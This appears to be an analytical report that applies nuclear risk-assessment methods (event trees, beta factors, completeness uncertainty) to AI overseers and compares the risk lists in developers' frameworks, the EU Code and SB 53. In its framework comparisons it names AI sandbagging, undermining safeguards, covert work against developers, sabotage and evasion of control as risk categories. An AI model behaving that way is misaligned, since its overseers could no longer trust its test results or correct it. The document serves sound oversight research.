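# Completeness uncertainty and unforeseen hazards in assessing AI oversight

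## Completeness uncertainty and overseers who check the same list of risks

Completeness uncertainty is doubt about the result of a risk assessment due to contributors to the risk that the assessment leaves out. The term comes from nuclear engineering, where analysts estimate how often an accident might damage a reactor core by listing the ways it could happen and adding up their frequencies. The total leaves out any accident that nobody thought to list. The same problem now arises in AI oversight, where developers' safety teams, outside evaluators, auditors, government institutes and regulators try to establish whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe. Here, "overseer" means any of these bodies, and an overseer's "risk list" is the set of risk categories it has promised, or is legally required, to check.

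Suppose five overseers competently examine one AI system for the same few categories of risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattack, and find no unacceptable risk. All five reports may be correct, yet the system could still cause a disaster by a route outside those categories. A reader of the reports sees five independent assurances, but none of them covers that route, and a sixth overseer with the same list would not cover it either.

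### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list accident scenarios, estimate the frequency and consequences of each, and add up the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, first developed PRAs of nuclear plants in the 1970s, according to its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Analysts begin by choosing the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They then look for initiating events, such as a broken cooling pipe, that could lead to that outcome.

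For each initiating event, the analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that forks at every safety system according to whether the system works or fails. Each path ends in either safe recovery or core damage. A second diagram, the fault tree, traces the failure of a single system back to the combinations of pump failures, valve failures and operator mistakes that could cause it. The analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each combination, and add up the results for all the paths that end in core damage.

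A small example, with invented numbers, appears in the NRC's *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (2016), a training course. A reactor has ten "transients" a year, disturbances that force it to shut down without any breach of the cooling circuit. Two safety systems stand ready, and the accident sequence requires both to fail. The first system needs a water tank, pump 1 and pump 2. The second needs the same tank and pump 3. The tank fails once in 100,000 demands and each pump once in 100. Three minimal combinations of failures defeat both systems:

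| What fails | Probability per transient | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The tank | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Pumps 1 and 3 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Pumps 2 and 3 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.00021 | 0.0021 |

The sequence therefore occurs about once in 480 years. (The NRC's objective for a real plant is core damage less than once in 10,000 years, all causes together.)

Suppose that a fourth cause, which nobody put into the trees, contributes another 0.0021 a year. The true frequency is then double the calculated one, but the table doesn't show this. The ranking of causes is also wrong. Pump 3 figures in 95 percent of the calculated frequency, so a manager would sensibly spend money on it, although it figures in less than half of the true frequency. According to the NRC course, excluding equipment from a model can distort such rankings. Lochbaum (2016), in *PRA Nuclear Power Safety*, reproduces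 a chart, fairly representative of one common type of American reactor, in which loss of outside electricity accounts for 39 percent of the core damage frequency and trouble with the instrument air system for 2 percent. NRC inspectors accordingly give far more of their time to the emergency diesel generators than to the air system, and none to hazards missing from the model.

The rest of the assessment therefore depends on the first step, finding the initiating events. The course lists several ways to do this: operating experience at the plant and at similar ones, a methodical study of how each component can fail, logic diagrams, expert judgment, and a review of other PRAs. Reviewing other PRAs is sensible, but it can also carry a gap in one team's list unnoticed into the next team's.

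### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The NRC explains how to handle such doubts in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). Drouin and colleagues set aside randomness, such as whether a given pump fails tonight, which the model's probabilities already represent. They divide the remaining uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, into three types. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, trace this division to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s.

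Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers that go into the model. Serious failures are rare, so an analyst may have to estimate a pump's failure rate from a few recorded cases, and the true rate could be much higher or lower. Analysts express this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the rate and carry that distribution through the calculation.

Model uncertainty arises when experts have several ways of representing part of the plant and none is clearly more correct than the others. One example is how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave after the seals lose cooling. Analysts usually pick one representation, then substitute the credible alternatives and check whether the result changes enough to alter the decision. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that model uncertainty is not sharply separate from parameter uncertainty, since changing a number can amount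 to a small change in the form of the model.

Completeness uncertainty concerns risk contributors that are missing from the model. Drouin and colleagues divide these into contributors that analysts know about but have not included and contributors that are unknown. Bensi and colleagues call them "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". Many known contributors are left out, mostly for good reasons. A plant may have no earthquake PRA, or its owner may have chosen not to model accidents during shutdown. Analysts may also lack a method for modelling a contributor. For example, they normally model operators failing to act but leave out most cases of operators doing the wrong thing, such as switching off a safety system, because they cannot reliably identify or quantify such errors.

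Parameter errors can make the estimated total risk too high or too low, but omitting an accident scenario can only lower the estimate, because every scenario adds to the sum. (Other omissions can raise it, as when an analyst gives no credit to a backup system that would have helped.) Missing scenarios are therefore the more dangerous kind of gap for anyone trying to judge whether a catastrophe is likely enough to worry about.

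Drouin and colleagues describe a lack of completeness as a limit on the scope of the model rather than an uncertainty in itself. The limit then causes uncertainty about the full range of contributors to risk. The same distinction applies to AI. An evaluator who writes "we tested for these four risks" has stated a scope, and that statement may not be in doubt. Doubt arises when a minister or a board reads the four results as a finding about the system's total risk.

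The remedies differ too. For a missing contributor they can name, analysts either extend the model or use a pessimistic calculation to show that the contributor cannot matter. Drouin and colleagues state that this works only for sources of incompleteness known to exist. For unknown sources, they turn to other means, such as safety margins, the distance kept between the expected condition and the limit at which harm begins. The NRC backgrounder adds defence in depth, successive layers of protection that prevent any single failure from leading to disaster. The training course recommends two further checks on completeness, comparison with other studies and peer review. Both are useful, but comparison finds a gap only if the other study does not share it, and a reviewer who learned from the same lists will tend to look in the same places.

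### Omitted, unlisted and underrated hazards

The division into known and unknown contributors is a little too coarse for an assessor of AI oversight. In a single entry of their examples, Drouin and colleagues put phenomena nobody has recognised alongside effects, such as ageing, that are widely recognised but have no agreed model. These two call for quite different work. A further group of hazards causes disasters even though they are already on the list of risks.

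An *omitted hazard* is one that the analysts know of but have left out of the assessment. An example from the NRC guidance is fires started by earthquakes, which a team with a limited budget may leave unmodelled because it judges their contribution negligible. Such omissions are routine. According to the NRC course, an analyst might consider 33 outside and plant-wide hazards, from avalanches to war, but the NRC's programme of plant examinations required analysis of only the handful believed to dominate the risk.

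An *unlisted hazard* appears on no overseer's list because nobody has recognised it, so any example has to come from the past. Chlorofluorocarbons came into use as refrigerants around 1930 and were valued because they were neither flammable nor poisonous, which were the dangers chemists knew to check. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Before then, any number of laboratories could have repeated the tests for fire and poison, and all of them would have passed the product.

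An *underrated hazard* is one that people recognised but judged much less likely or less serious than it was. The standard case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett point out in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that engineers knew before the accident that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints could fail at low temperatures. The engineers underestimated the danger, largely because earlier flights had succeeded and nobody had properly validated the models. The paper makes the same point about the insulating foam that fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

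Benjamin and colleagues treat unknown and underappreciated risks together because both make the true risk exceed the calculated one, and they want a margin large enough to cover the difference. That is reasonable for setting a margin, but not for repairing a system of oversight, because the two kinds of risk require spending money on different things. An overseer can deal with a known hazard that was left out of the assessment through analysis, by adding it or by showing that it is too small to matter. Nobody can calculate the risk from a particular hazard before someone has thought of it, so the overseer can only search for new hazards and maintain protections that would work whatever the hazard turned out to be.

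A longer list doesn't help with an underrated hazard, because the hazard is already on the list and the estimate beside it is wrong. More realistic testing helps, as does revising the estimate in response to minor damage and near misses. But Benjamin and colleagues note that tests of separate parts tend not to reveal such failures, and that tests of the whole system in flight conditions cost too much to repeat often enough to demonstrate a low probability. An AI overseer underrates a hazard when it tests for the right capability with a test too weak to bring it out. From outside, this can look just like a missing category, and an assessor who confuses the two will recommend the wrong fix.

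### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Engineers install duplicate safeguards on the assumption that they will rarely fail together. In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail through one shared cause, such as a design fault, a manufacturing error, a maintenance mistake, or heat or corrosion that reaches all of them. The tank in the worked example above is a shared cause that appears on the plant diagram, and the fault trees include it. The NRC course uses "common-cause failure" only for failures whose shared cause the trees do not show explicitly, such as one design defect in several similar valves.

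The beta factor is the fraction of a safeguard's failures that also disable the other safeguards of its kind. Analysts estimate it from failure records. In the course's example, pumps of one type failed to start 47 times, and 10 of those were common-cause failures, so the beta factor is about 0.21. The factor ranges from zero, when the safeguards fail independently, to one, when every failure disables all of them and the duplicates add no protection.

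Several overseers checking one AI system are duplicate safeguards in this sense, and a shared risk list is an obvious candidate for the shared cause.

### Where AI overseers get their lists

A developer's safety team works from its own company's policy, commonly a published framework that names a few dangerous capabilities and the level at which the company must add safeguards for each. An outside evaluator usually depends on the developer for access to the system, and its list of risks tends to follow the terms of that access and the tests its staff already know how to run. An auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard or with the company's own promises, and can truthfully certify full compliance with a framework that leaves out the hazard that matters.

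Ministers set a government institute's remit, and the specialists it hires use their judgment to fill in the details. A regulator has less freedom because its list of risks comes from a statute or a code made under one. The drafters of these texts will normally have consulted developers and researchers about the risks. The same categories could easily end up on all of these overseers' lists, and an assessor can find out whether they have by reading the lists.

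### What an assessor has to find out

The order of the questions matters, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. Which hazards do the overseers' lists share, and which known hazards does each leave out?
2. If the lists largely coincide, how much protection do several overseers give beyond what one would give?
3. Who is searching for hazards that nobody has listed, and by what method?
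4. How much of the risk did earlier assessments of reactors and spacecraft leave out, so far as later experience has shown?
5. Does that record, or any other evidence, support an estimate of the unlisted share, the fraction of total catastrophic risk from AI that comes from unlisted hazards?
6. Which protections would still work against a hazard that nobody had named?
7. When an incident exposes a gap, does anyone change the lists?
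8. After all this, what can the assessor honestly claim about hazards that nobody has foreseen?

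## Comparing the risk lists that AI overseers use

An assessor can find out which hazards the overseers' lists share by drawing up a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each overseer. Most of the work is clerical, but whether the table is useful depends on a few early decisions.

A broad catalogue of AI risks, of the kind academic researchers compile, is a better source for the table's rows than the overseers' own lists. If the rows came from those lists, a hazard that all the overseers leave out would have no row. With a catalogue, the table can show such a hazard, but only if the catalogue includes it.

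Each column should stand for one dated document, because companies revise their lists often and may keep two at once. Anthropic, which develops Claude, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Relying on secondhand accounts instead of the documents can put errors in the columns. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still lists harmful persuasion among the risks in OpenAI's main framework, sixteen months after OpenAI removed it. Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment* attributes Google DeepMind's framework to OpenAI.

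The table below shows how far each document covers each hazard. "Full" means the document names the hazard as one to check or manage. "Part" means the coverage is provisional, left to research, or limited to some of the hazard. A dash means the document has no category for the hazard.

### The lists as they now stand

OpenAI has two lists. The older one is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. For each category, OpenAI describes a High level of capability, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which requires them even during development. Five "Research Categories" still need better threat models or tests: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining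 safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September it was still using the old Critical threshold to classify its Astra model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

The newer list is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The list covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control.

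Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, has four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon;
- AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones;
- AI with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe;
- AI that automates or greatly speeds up research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself.

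None of the four is for cyberattack, nuclear weapons or manipulation. Anthropic writes that the policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and that separate documents cover further legal requirements. A dash in this column therefore describes only the policy, and the company may still test for the hazard.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

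The EU Code specifies four systemic risks, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists as cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the Code also promise to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Of the documents compared here, the Code gives developers the broadest duty to add risks to their lists, but this duty has had little visible effect on OpenAI's list. OpenAI's 2026 framework, which doubles as its public summary under the Code, describes "structured processes" for identifying systemic risks, but the company ended up with the same four categories that the Code specifies.

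California's legislators defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow the California law closely, so the two laws share a row in the comparison.

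| Hazard | OpenAI 2025 | OpenAI 2026 | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code (specified risks) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | full | full | full | full | full | full |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | part | part | – | full | full | full |
| Cyberattack | full | full | – | full | full | part |
| Automated AI research | full | part | full | full | part | – |
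| Loss of human control | part | part | full | part | full | full |
| Manipulation of the public | – | part | – | full | full | – |
| Concentration of power | – | – | part | – | – | – |
| Harmful interaction among many AI systems | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Competitive racing that erodes safety | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The two government institutes that do most of the official testing would add little to the lower rows. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The UK's AI Security Institute covers a wider range. It tests for chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour, examines how well safeguards hold up, and studies effects on society, including persuasion.

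The same mark can stand for disasters of very different sizes. OpenAI's 2025 framework set the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 2026 framework included risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that killed 300 people would count under it but fall below the 2025 threshold. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

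### How categories spread from one document to another

Much of the content in the six columns comes from common sources. OpenAI's 2026 definitions follow the EU Code almost phrase for phrase. In both documents, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model, and manipulation is a "strategic distortion" of human behaviour. Google DeepMind's framework, which appeared two months after the Code, uses nearly the same words about control in a passage that Winsome Marketing quotes. OpenAI's definition of loss of control also includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, which is wording from the California statute.

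OpenAI took the names of the hazards in its 2026 framework from regulators and much of the measurement from its own earlier work. For CBRN and cyber offence, the upper two capability levels repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the 2025 framework, mostly word for word. An assessor who counts this column as a new judgment about which hazards matter is therefore counting the same judgments twice.

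Companies also borrow from one another, sometimes openly. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing categories and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. In 2026 OpenAI credited METR, a non-profit evaluator, with first proposing responsible scaling policies. In an October 2024 entry in its published change log, Anthropic (2026) described its own policy as an example from which others might draw inspiration.

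Some of the risks in the table were listed before OpenAI or Anthropic had published a framework. In July 2023, seven companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities and self-replication. Most of the rows with many entries cover risks that appeared in some form in that promise, but manipulation did not.

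Shared wording proves that someone copied the words, but experts working separately might still all put biological weapons first because those weapons really are the greatest danger. An assessor should still record the 2023 commitments as a common source for the weapons and cyber rows, and the EU Code as a common source for the control and manipulation rows. The evidence of copying is weakest for automated AI research, where the companies chose such different tests that each has probably thought about the risk itself. One form of OpenAI's Critical threshold is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress.

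### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back

The fullest account of this episode is *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* by Andrew Maynard (2026), who studies risk and emerging technology. It begins with OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. At that time, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical.

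In April 2025 OpenAI published five criteria for tracking a capability:

1. Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests exist, or someone can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. The harm would meet the framework's definition of "severe".
4. People could not already do the same thing with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or nobody could remedy it.

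OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It argued that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. It also did not make persuasion a Research Category, although that tier existed for dangers that could not yet meet the criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that some outside safety experts praised the revision's clearer categories and its new emphasis on replication and the evasion of safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns.

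Thirteen months later, OpenAI brought persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation", which it defines to include influence operations and election interference. The company calls its approach exploratory. It sets three capability tiers for each of the document's other three risks and estimates their severity and probability, but does neither for harmful manipulation, so the category no longer has the graded scale it had in 2023. OpenAI still maintains that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. A table of ticks would show persuasion as present, absent and present again, whereas the graded marks show full coverage, then a dash, then partial coverage.

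Maynard finds little evidence that the danger suddenly grew in the intervening year. He argues instead that regulators in California and the EU had begun to influence the list. His explanation is stronger for the EU than for California, because the EU Code names manipulation and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. A developer that answered only to California would have had no comparable reason to restore the row.

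### Which hazards companies choose to track

Maynard compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identified four filters that determine which risks tend to survive in the frameworks the companies write for themselves. A risk is more likely to stay if the company can test for it, if the harm is large, if an outsider can check the work, and if managing it does not put the company at a disadvantage against rivals. Maynard calls the risks that are left out "orphan risks". He found that companies describe harmful manipulation fluently where the law requires disclosure, but most of them leave it out of their own frameworks.

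Maynard says he spent two days developing a draft of the paper with Fable 5, an Anthropic model, then rewrote it himself over three days. Anthropic is one of the four companies he compares, which is a further reason to check his claims against the frameworks. His history of the persuasion category matches OpenAI's texts. His general claim about manipulation also fits the frameworks, since neither OpenAI's 2025 framework nor Anthropic's policy has a threshold for it. Google DeepMind is an exception, though perhaps only a partial one, because some weeks before its new framework appeared, Google had announced that it would sign the EU Code.

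Two of the filters, measurability and severity, are among OpenAI's published criteria. Anthropic's threshold for automated research names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as fields of concern, but Anthropic currently tests only for AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes the same pattern across the field. Published risk scenarios tend to concentrate on a single domain, such as cyberattack or biological weapons, and analysts choose what to quantify more by what they can measure than by which causal paths look most dangerous.

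The evidence for the auditability and competitive cost filters is thinner. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives them as reasons for leaving a hazard off a list. Anthropic discusses competition at length, and now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because a careful developer that paused might let careless ones set the pace. But that argument is about how strong the safeguards should be, not which hazards to list. An assessor should treat these two filters as Maynard's interpretation, which is plausible but unproven.

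OpenAI's criteria also require a harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, a filter that Maynard's four do not capture. This makes slow damage, such as a gradual decline in people's ability to check what AI systems tell them, less likely to qualify. The criteria also require an identifiable causal path, which excludes unlisted hazards entirely.

In its explanation of the latest rewrite, Anthropic describes its policy as an attempt to address "AI risks that are not present at the time the policy is written". The company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. This works for future dangers as long as someone can describe them in advance.

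### What the broad catalogues contain

The academic literature has a much longer list of risks than these overseers use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups the sources of catastrophe into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The overseers' lists cover much of malicious use and rogue AIs, but they have no category for a race in which companies or armies hand decisions to AI systems too early, or for an accident caused by a developer's poor safety culture. Companies write about both subjects as background to their policies or as management matters, but no test result depends on them.

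The largest catalogue is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Peter Slattery and colleagues published in 2024. They extracted 777 entries from 43 earlier classifications of AI risk and sorted the entries into seven domains and 23 subdomains. The average classification mentioned 34 percent of the subdomains, and nearly a quarter of the classifications mentioned fewer than 20 percent. The most comprehensive one covered about 70 percent, so an assessor who relied on it alone would have missed about seven subdomains.

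These percentages show how partial any one group's view of AI risks tends to be, including the view of researchers who set out to classify them. They do not show that the overseers miss two-thirds of catastrophic risk, because they count subdomains without weighting them by likelihood or severity. The repository also includes harms of every size, such as biased decisions and breaches of privacy, and a list of potential catastrophes can reasonably omit many of them.

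The catalogue also has gaps, because it includes only risks that somebody has already written down. The MIT researchers later added a subdomain to the original 23 for risks from interactions between AI systems. The repository is a good source of risks for an assessor to consider, but it gives little indication of how many are still missing.

Before treating an empty row as a serious gap, an assessor should ask whether the hazard could cause harm on the scale that the overseers are meant to prevent. This test will rule out some rows, but not concentration of power, since a small group that used AI to take control of a state could do damage on any scale. Anthropic comes closest to covering this hazard. Its policy mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" and, for the most capable systems, recommends controls that would bind even a company's chief executive.

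### When two lists are the same list

Headings are a poor basis for comparing risk lists, because lists that are worded differently can cover the same risks and share the same gaps. Under its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model can help "novice" actors, people with a basic relevant technical background, to create known threats. Anthropic asks whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy "non-novel" weapons. An evaluator would run much the same tests for both. Both sets of tests would also miss some of the same harms. If thousands of hospitals relied on one model that gave them all the same subtly wrong advice about doses, the model would still pass, because the harm involves no malicious user, no weapon and no escape from human control.

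One heading can also cover different hazards. OpenAI's 2026 framework includes nuclear weapons under "CBRN", but its two upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. California's statute counts a cyberattack when the model acts without meaningful human supervision. That clause excludes attacks in which a criminal gang directs the model through each step, which are a central concern of OpenAI's framework.

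A more reliable method is to write a set of short accident scenarios, including several from the empty rows of the table, and check whether each list would require the overseer to test for them. Two lists that cover the same scenarios are equivalent for oversight, even if they are worded differently. The hospital case is only one sentence long, and it distinguishes the lists better than any comparison of definitions.

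The same method applies to outside evaluators, because having several of them can give a false impression of breadth. OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside its laboratories. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. The variety of methods is valuable, but nearly all of the work belongs in the row for loss of control. OpenAI hopes that the evaluators will also "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", and their access to training data and source code gives them some chance of doing so, but none of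 them is assigned to look at manipulation or the hospital case.

### The case for short shared lists

Overseers have good reasons to keep their lists short and similar. Testing one hazard seriously is expensive. OpenAI describes biological evaluations that cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to release, and it may add laboratory studies and independent experts when the automated results warrant them. No company could do that for 777 entries. A team that tried would end up using a questionnaire for most of them, and a shallow test can be worse than none if a pass reassures readers. OpenAI also argues that its high bar for severity helps the gravest risks get attention proportionate to their size.

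Similar lists also let outsiders compare results. If two developers test for the same biological scenario, a regulator can see which model is more dangerous, and a government institute can repeat a developer's test and find any mistakes. The regulator can also hold a company to a named threshold much more easily than to a general duty to be careful. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a similar choice about outside hazards to nuclear plants.

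However, a short list tends to stay short. Companies build tests for the hazards on the list and researchers improve those tests, so the hazards become easier to measure. A hazard that isn't on the list attracts less of this work and remains hard to measure, which under criteria like OpenAI's is a reason to keep it off. OpenAI's Research Categories are a sensible way to break this cycle, because they direct money to hazards that nobody can yet measure well. Persuasion would have been a natural candidate for a Research Category in 2025.

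Revising a list does not necessarily widen it either. Anthropic says that in March 2025 it added a weapons threshold for state programmes with moderate resources and split its threshold for AI research in two. In April 2026 it clarified the wording on AI research, and in May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. These changes improve the tests for hazards the company had already identified. Sabotage by misaligned AI now has its own row, but it was already in the policy as something to examine once a model crossed a threshold for AI research.

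The arguments for sharing apply to individual rows. Two overseers can compare their findings on biological weapons if they define that hazard in the same way, even if one list includes hazards that the other omits. A government institute could test for the common categories using the common definitions, then add two hazards from the table that no other overseer had taken on. It would have to pay for two more sets of tests, but its results on the shared hazards would remain comparable.

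## What common-cause analysis shows when a hazard is on no list

When several overseers check the same hazards, the value of adding another depends on how often they all fail together. Nuclear analysts have studied that question for pumps and valves since the 1980s. Their simplest model, the beta factor, also applies to overseers if we add a separate term for hazards that nobody has listed.

### The calculation

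Suppose that the overseers share one list. Most of the catastrophic risk from an AI system may come from hazards on that list, while the unlisted share, u, comes from hazards that nobody has recognised. Let m_L be the chance that every overseer misses a listed hazard, and m_U the chance that every overseer misses an unlisted one. The chance that a hazard passes them all is then

(1−u)·m_L + u·m_U

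The formula weights each hazard by the risk it contributes, so the result is the fraction of catastrophic risk that the overseers let through. It is not the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how dangerous the AI system is. The formula assumes that someone acts on whatever the overseers find.

Take three overseers who each miss a listed hazard with probability q. A fraction β of each overseer's misses come from a cause that defeats the other two as well, such as a weak test that all three copied from the same source. The other misses are independent. All three can therefore miss the hazard through three separate mistakes, with probability ((1−β)q)³, or through one shared mistake, with probability βq:

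m_L = ((1−β)q)³ + βq

(The sum slightly overcounts cases in which both happen, but with small probabilities the difference is negligible.)

Suppose q, β and u are all 0.1, and m_U is 1 because overseers who test only for listed hazards have no test that an unlisted one would fail. The probability of three separate mistakes is 0.09³, or about 0.0007, and the probability of a shared mistake is 0.01, so m_L is about 0.0107. Listed hazards make up nine-tenths of the risk and contribute about 0.0097 to the risk missed, while unlisted hazards contribute 0.1. The overseers therefore catch almost 99 percent of the listed risk but miss about 11 percent of the total risk, and more than nine-tenths of what they miss comes from unlisted hazards.

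Adding a fourth overseer with the same list reduces the total only to 0.109. It lowers the chance that every overseer misses a listed hazard through a separate mistake, but that chance was already tiny, and the risks from the shared mistake and the unlisted hazards don't change. Adding a hundred more overseers would leave the total at 0.109. Removing every common-cause failure among listed hazards (β = 0) brings it to 0.101.

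Halving either u or m_U brings the total to 0.060. To halve u, somebody would have to recognise enough new hazards to move half of the unlisted risk onto the lists, where the overseers would test for it. If m_U is halved instead, the hazards stay off the lists, but at least one overseer notices half of them.

### How far the answer depends on the unlisted share

These results depend heavily on the assumed value of u. The table repeats the calculation for two smaller values and leaves everything else unchanged.

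| Change | u = 0.1 | u = 0.02 | u = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three overseers) | 0.110 | 0.031 | 0.0117 |
| Add a fourth overseer | 0.109 | 0.030 | 0.0111 |
| Remove common-cause failure among listed hazards | 0.101 | 0.021 | 0.0020 |
| Halve u | 0.060 | 0.021 | 0.0112 |
| Halve m_U | 0.060 | 0.021 | 0.0112 |

If the lists cover 99.9 percent of the risk, the most useful work is making the overseers' tests less alike, and looking for new hazards achieves little. If the unlisted share, u, is a tenth, looking for new hazards is more useful. The two kinds of work are about equally valuable when u is just under 0.02. The calculation does not determine which value of u applies to AI, and estimating it is a separate and harder problem. Someone who argues for or against a fourth overseer has usually assumed a value of u without stating it.

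The value of β matters much less when u is large. For comparison, *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives common-cause figures that Idaho National Laboratory prepared for the NRC. In a group of three similar reactor components, about 5 in every 1,000 failure events disable all three, and another 14 disable two. In the previous set, based on older data, the figure for all three was 9 in 1,000. Because each event that disables the whole group involves three component failures, such events account for about 1.4 percent of component failures.

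With that figure as β, the total in the first column is 0.102. With the 0.21 that the NRC's training course derives for one type of pump, it is 0.119. So a fifteenfold difference in β changes the total by less than 0.02. Even if β were 1, which would mean the second and third overseers added no protection, the total would be 0.19, and more than half of that would still come from unlisted hazards.

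The formula overstates the overseers' reliability a little because it treats q as known. Nobody knows how often an evaluator misses a dangerous capability, and if the science of testing is worse than people think, it is worse for all three overseers at once. Suppose that q is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, and is the same for all three. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of three separate misses is nearly three times as high, because almost all of the average of q³ comes from the 0.18 case. Drouin and colleagues devote an appendix to this effect, which they call the state-of-knowledge correlation. It hardly matters when u is 0.1, but at u = 0.001 it nearly doubles the smallest figure in the table, from 0.0020 to 0.0039.

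### The shared list as a common cause

A common-cause analyst has to find out which safeguards could fail together, and why, before anyone estimates β. This step is more useful to an assessor of AI oversight than the estimate itself.

Ma and Kvarfordt list the conditions a set of failures must meet to enter the NRC's common-cause database. Two or more components in the same system at one plant must fail or degrade, close enough in time to make it uncertain whether the system could do its task. The failures must come from a single shared cause, and a "coupling mechanism" must link the components, making others in the group vulnerable to the same cause. Equipment outside the components' own boundary must not have caused the failures.

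When three overseers pass an AI system because none of them had the relevant hazard on its list, the case easily meets the first two conditions. The shared cause is the gap in the list, and the coupling mechanism is whatever gave all three the same list, perhaps a statute, a definition copied from the EU Code, or a contract that fixes what an evaluator may test. The distinction matters because nobody can repair the gap before knowing what is missing, but an assessor can trace how the list spread and recommend that one overseer draw up its list differently.

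The condition about outside equipment excludes shared causes that already have their own place in the fault tree, like the water tank in the NRC course's example. Once an assessor has found a shared risk list, it should also have its own place in the calculation, which the term u·m_U provides. Including it in β would hide it in a number that people would normally estimate from tests for listed hazards.

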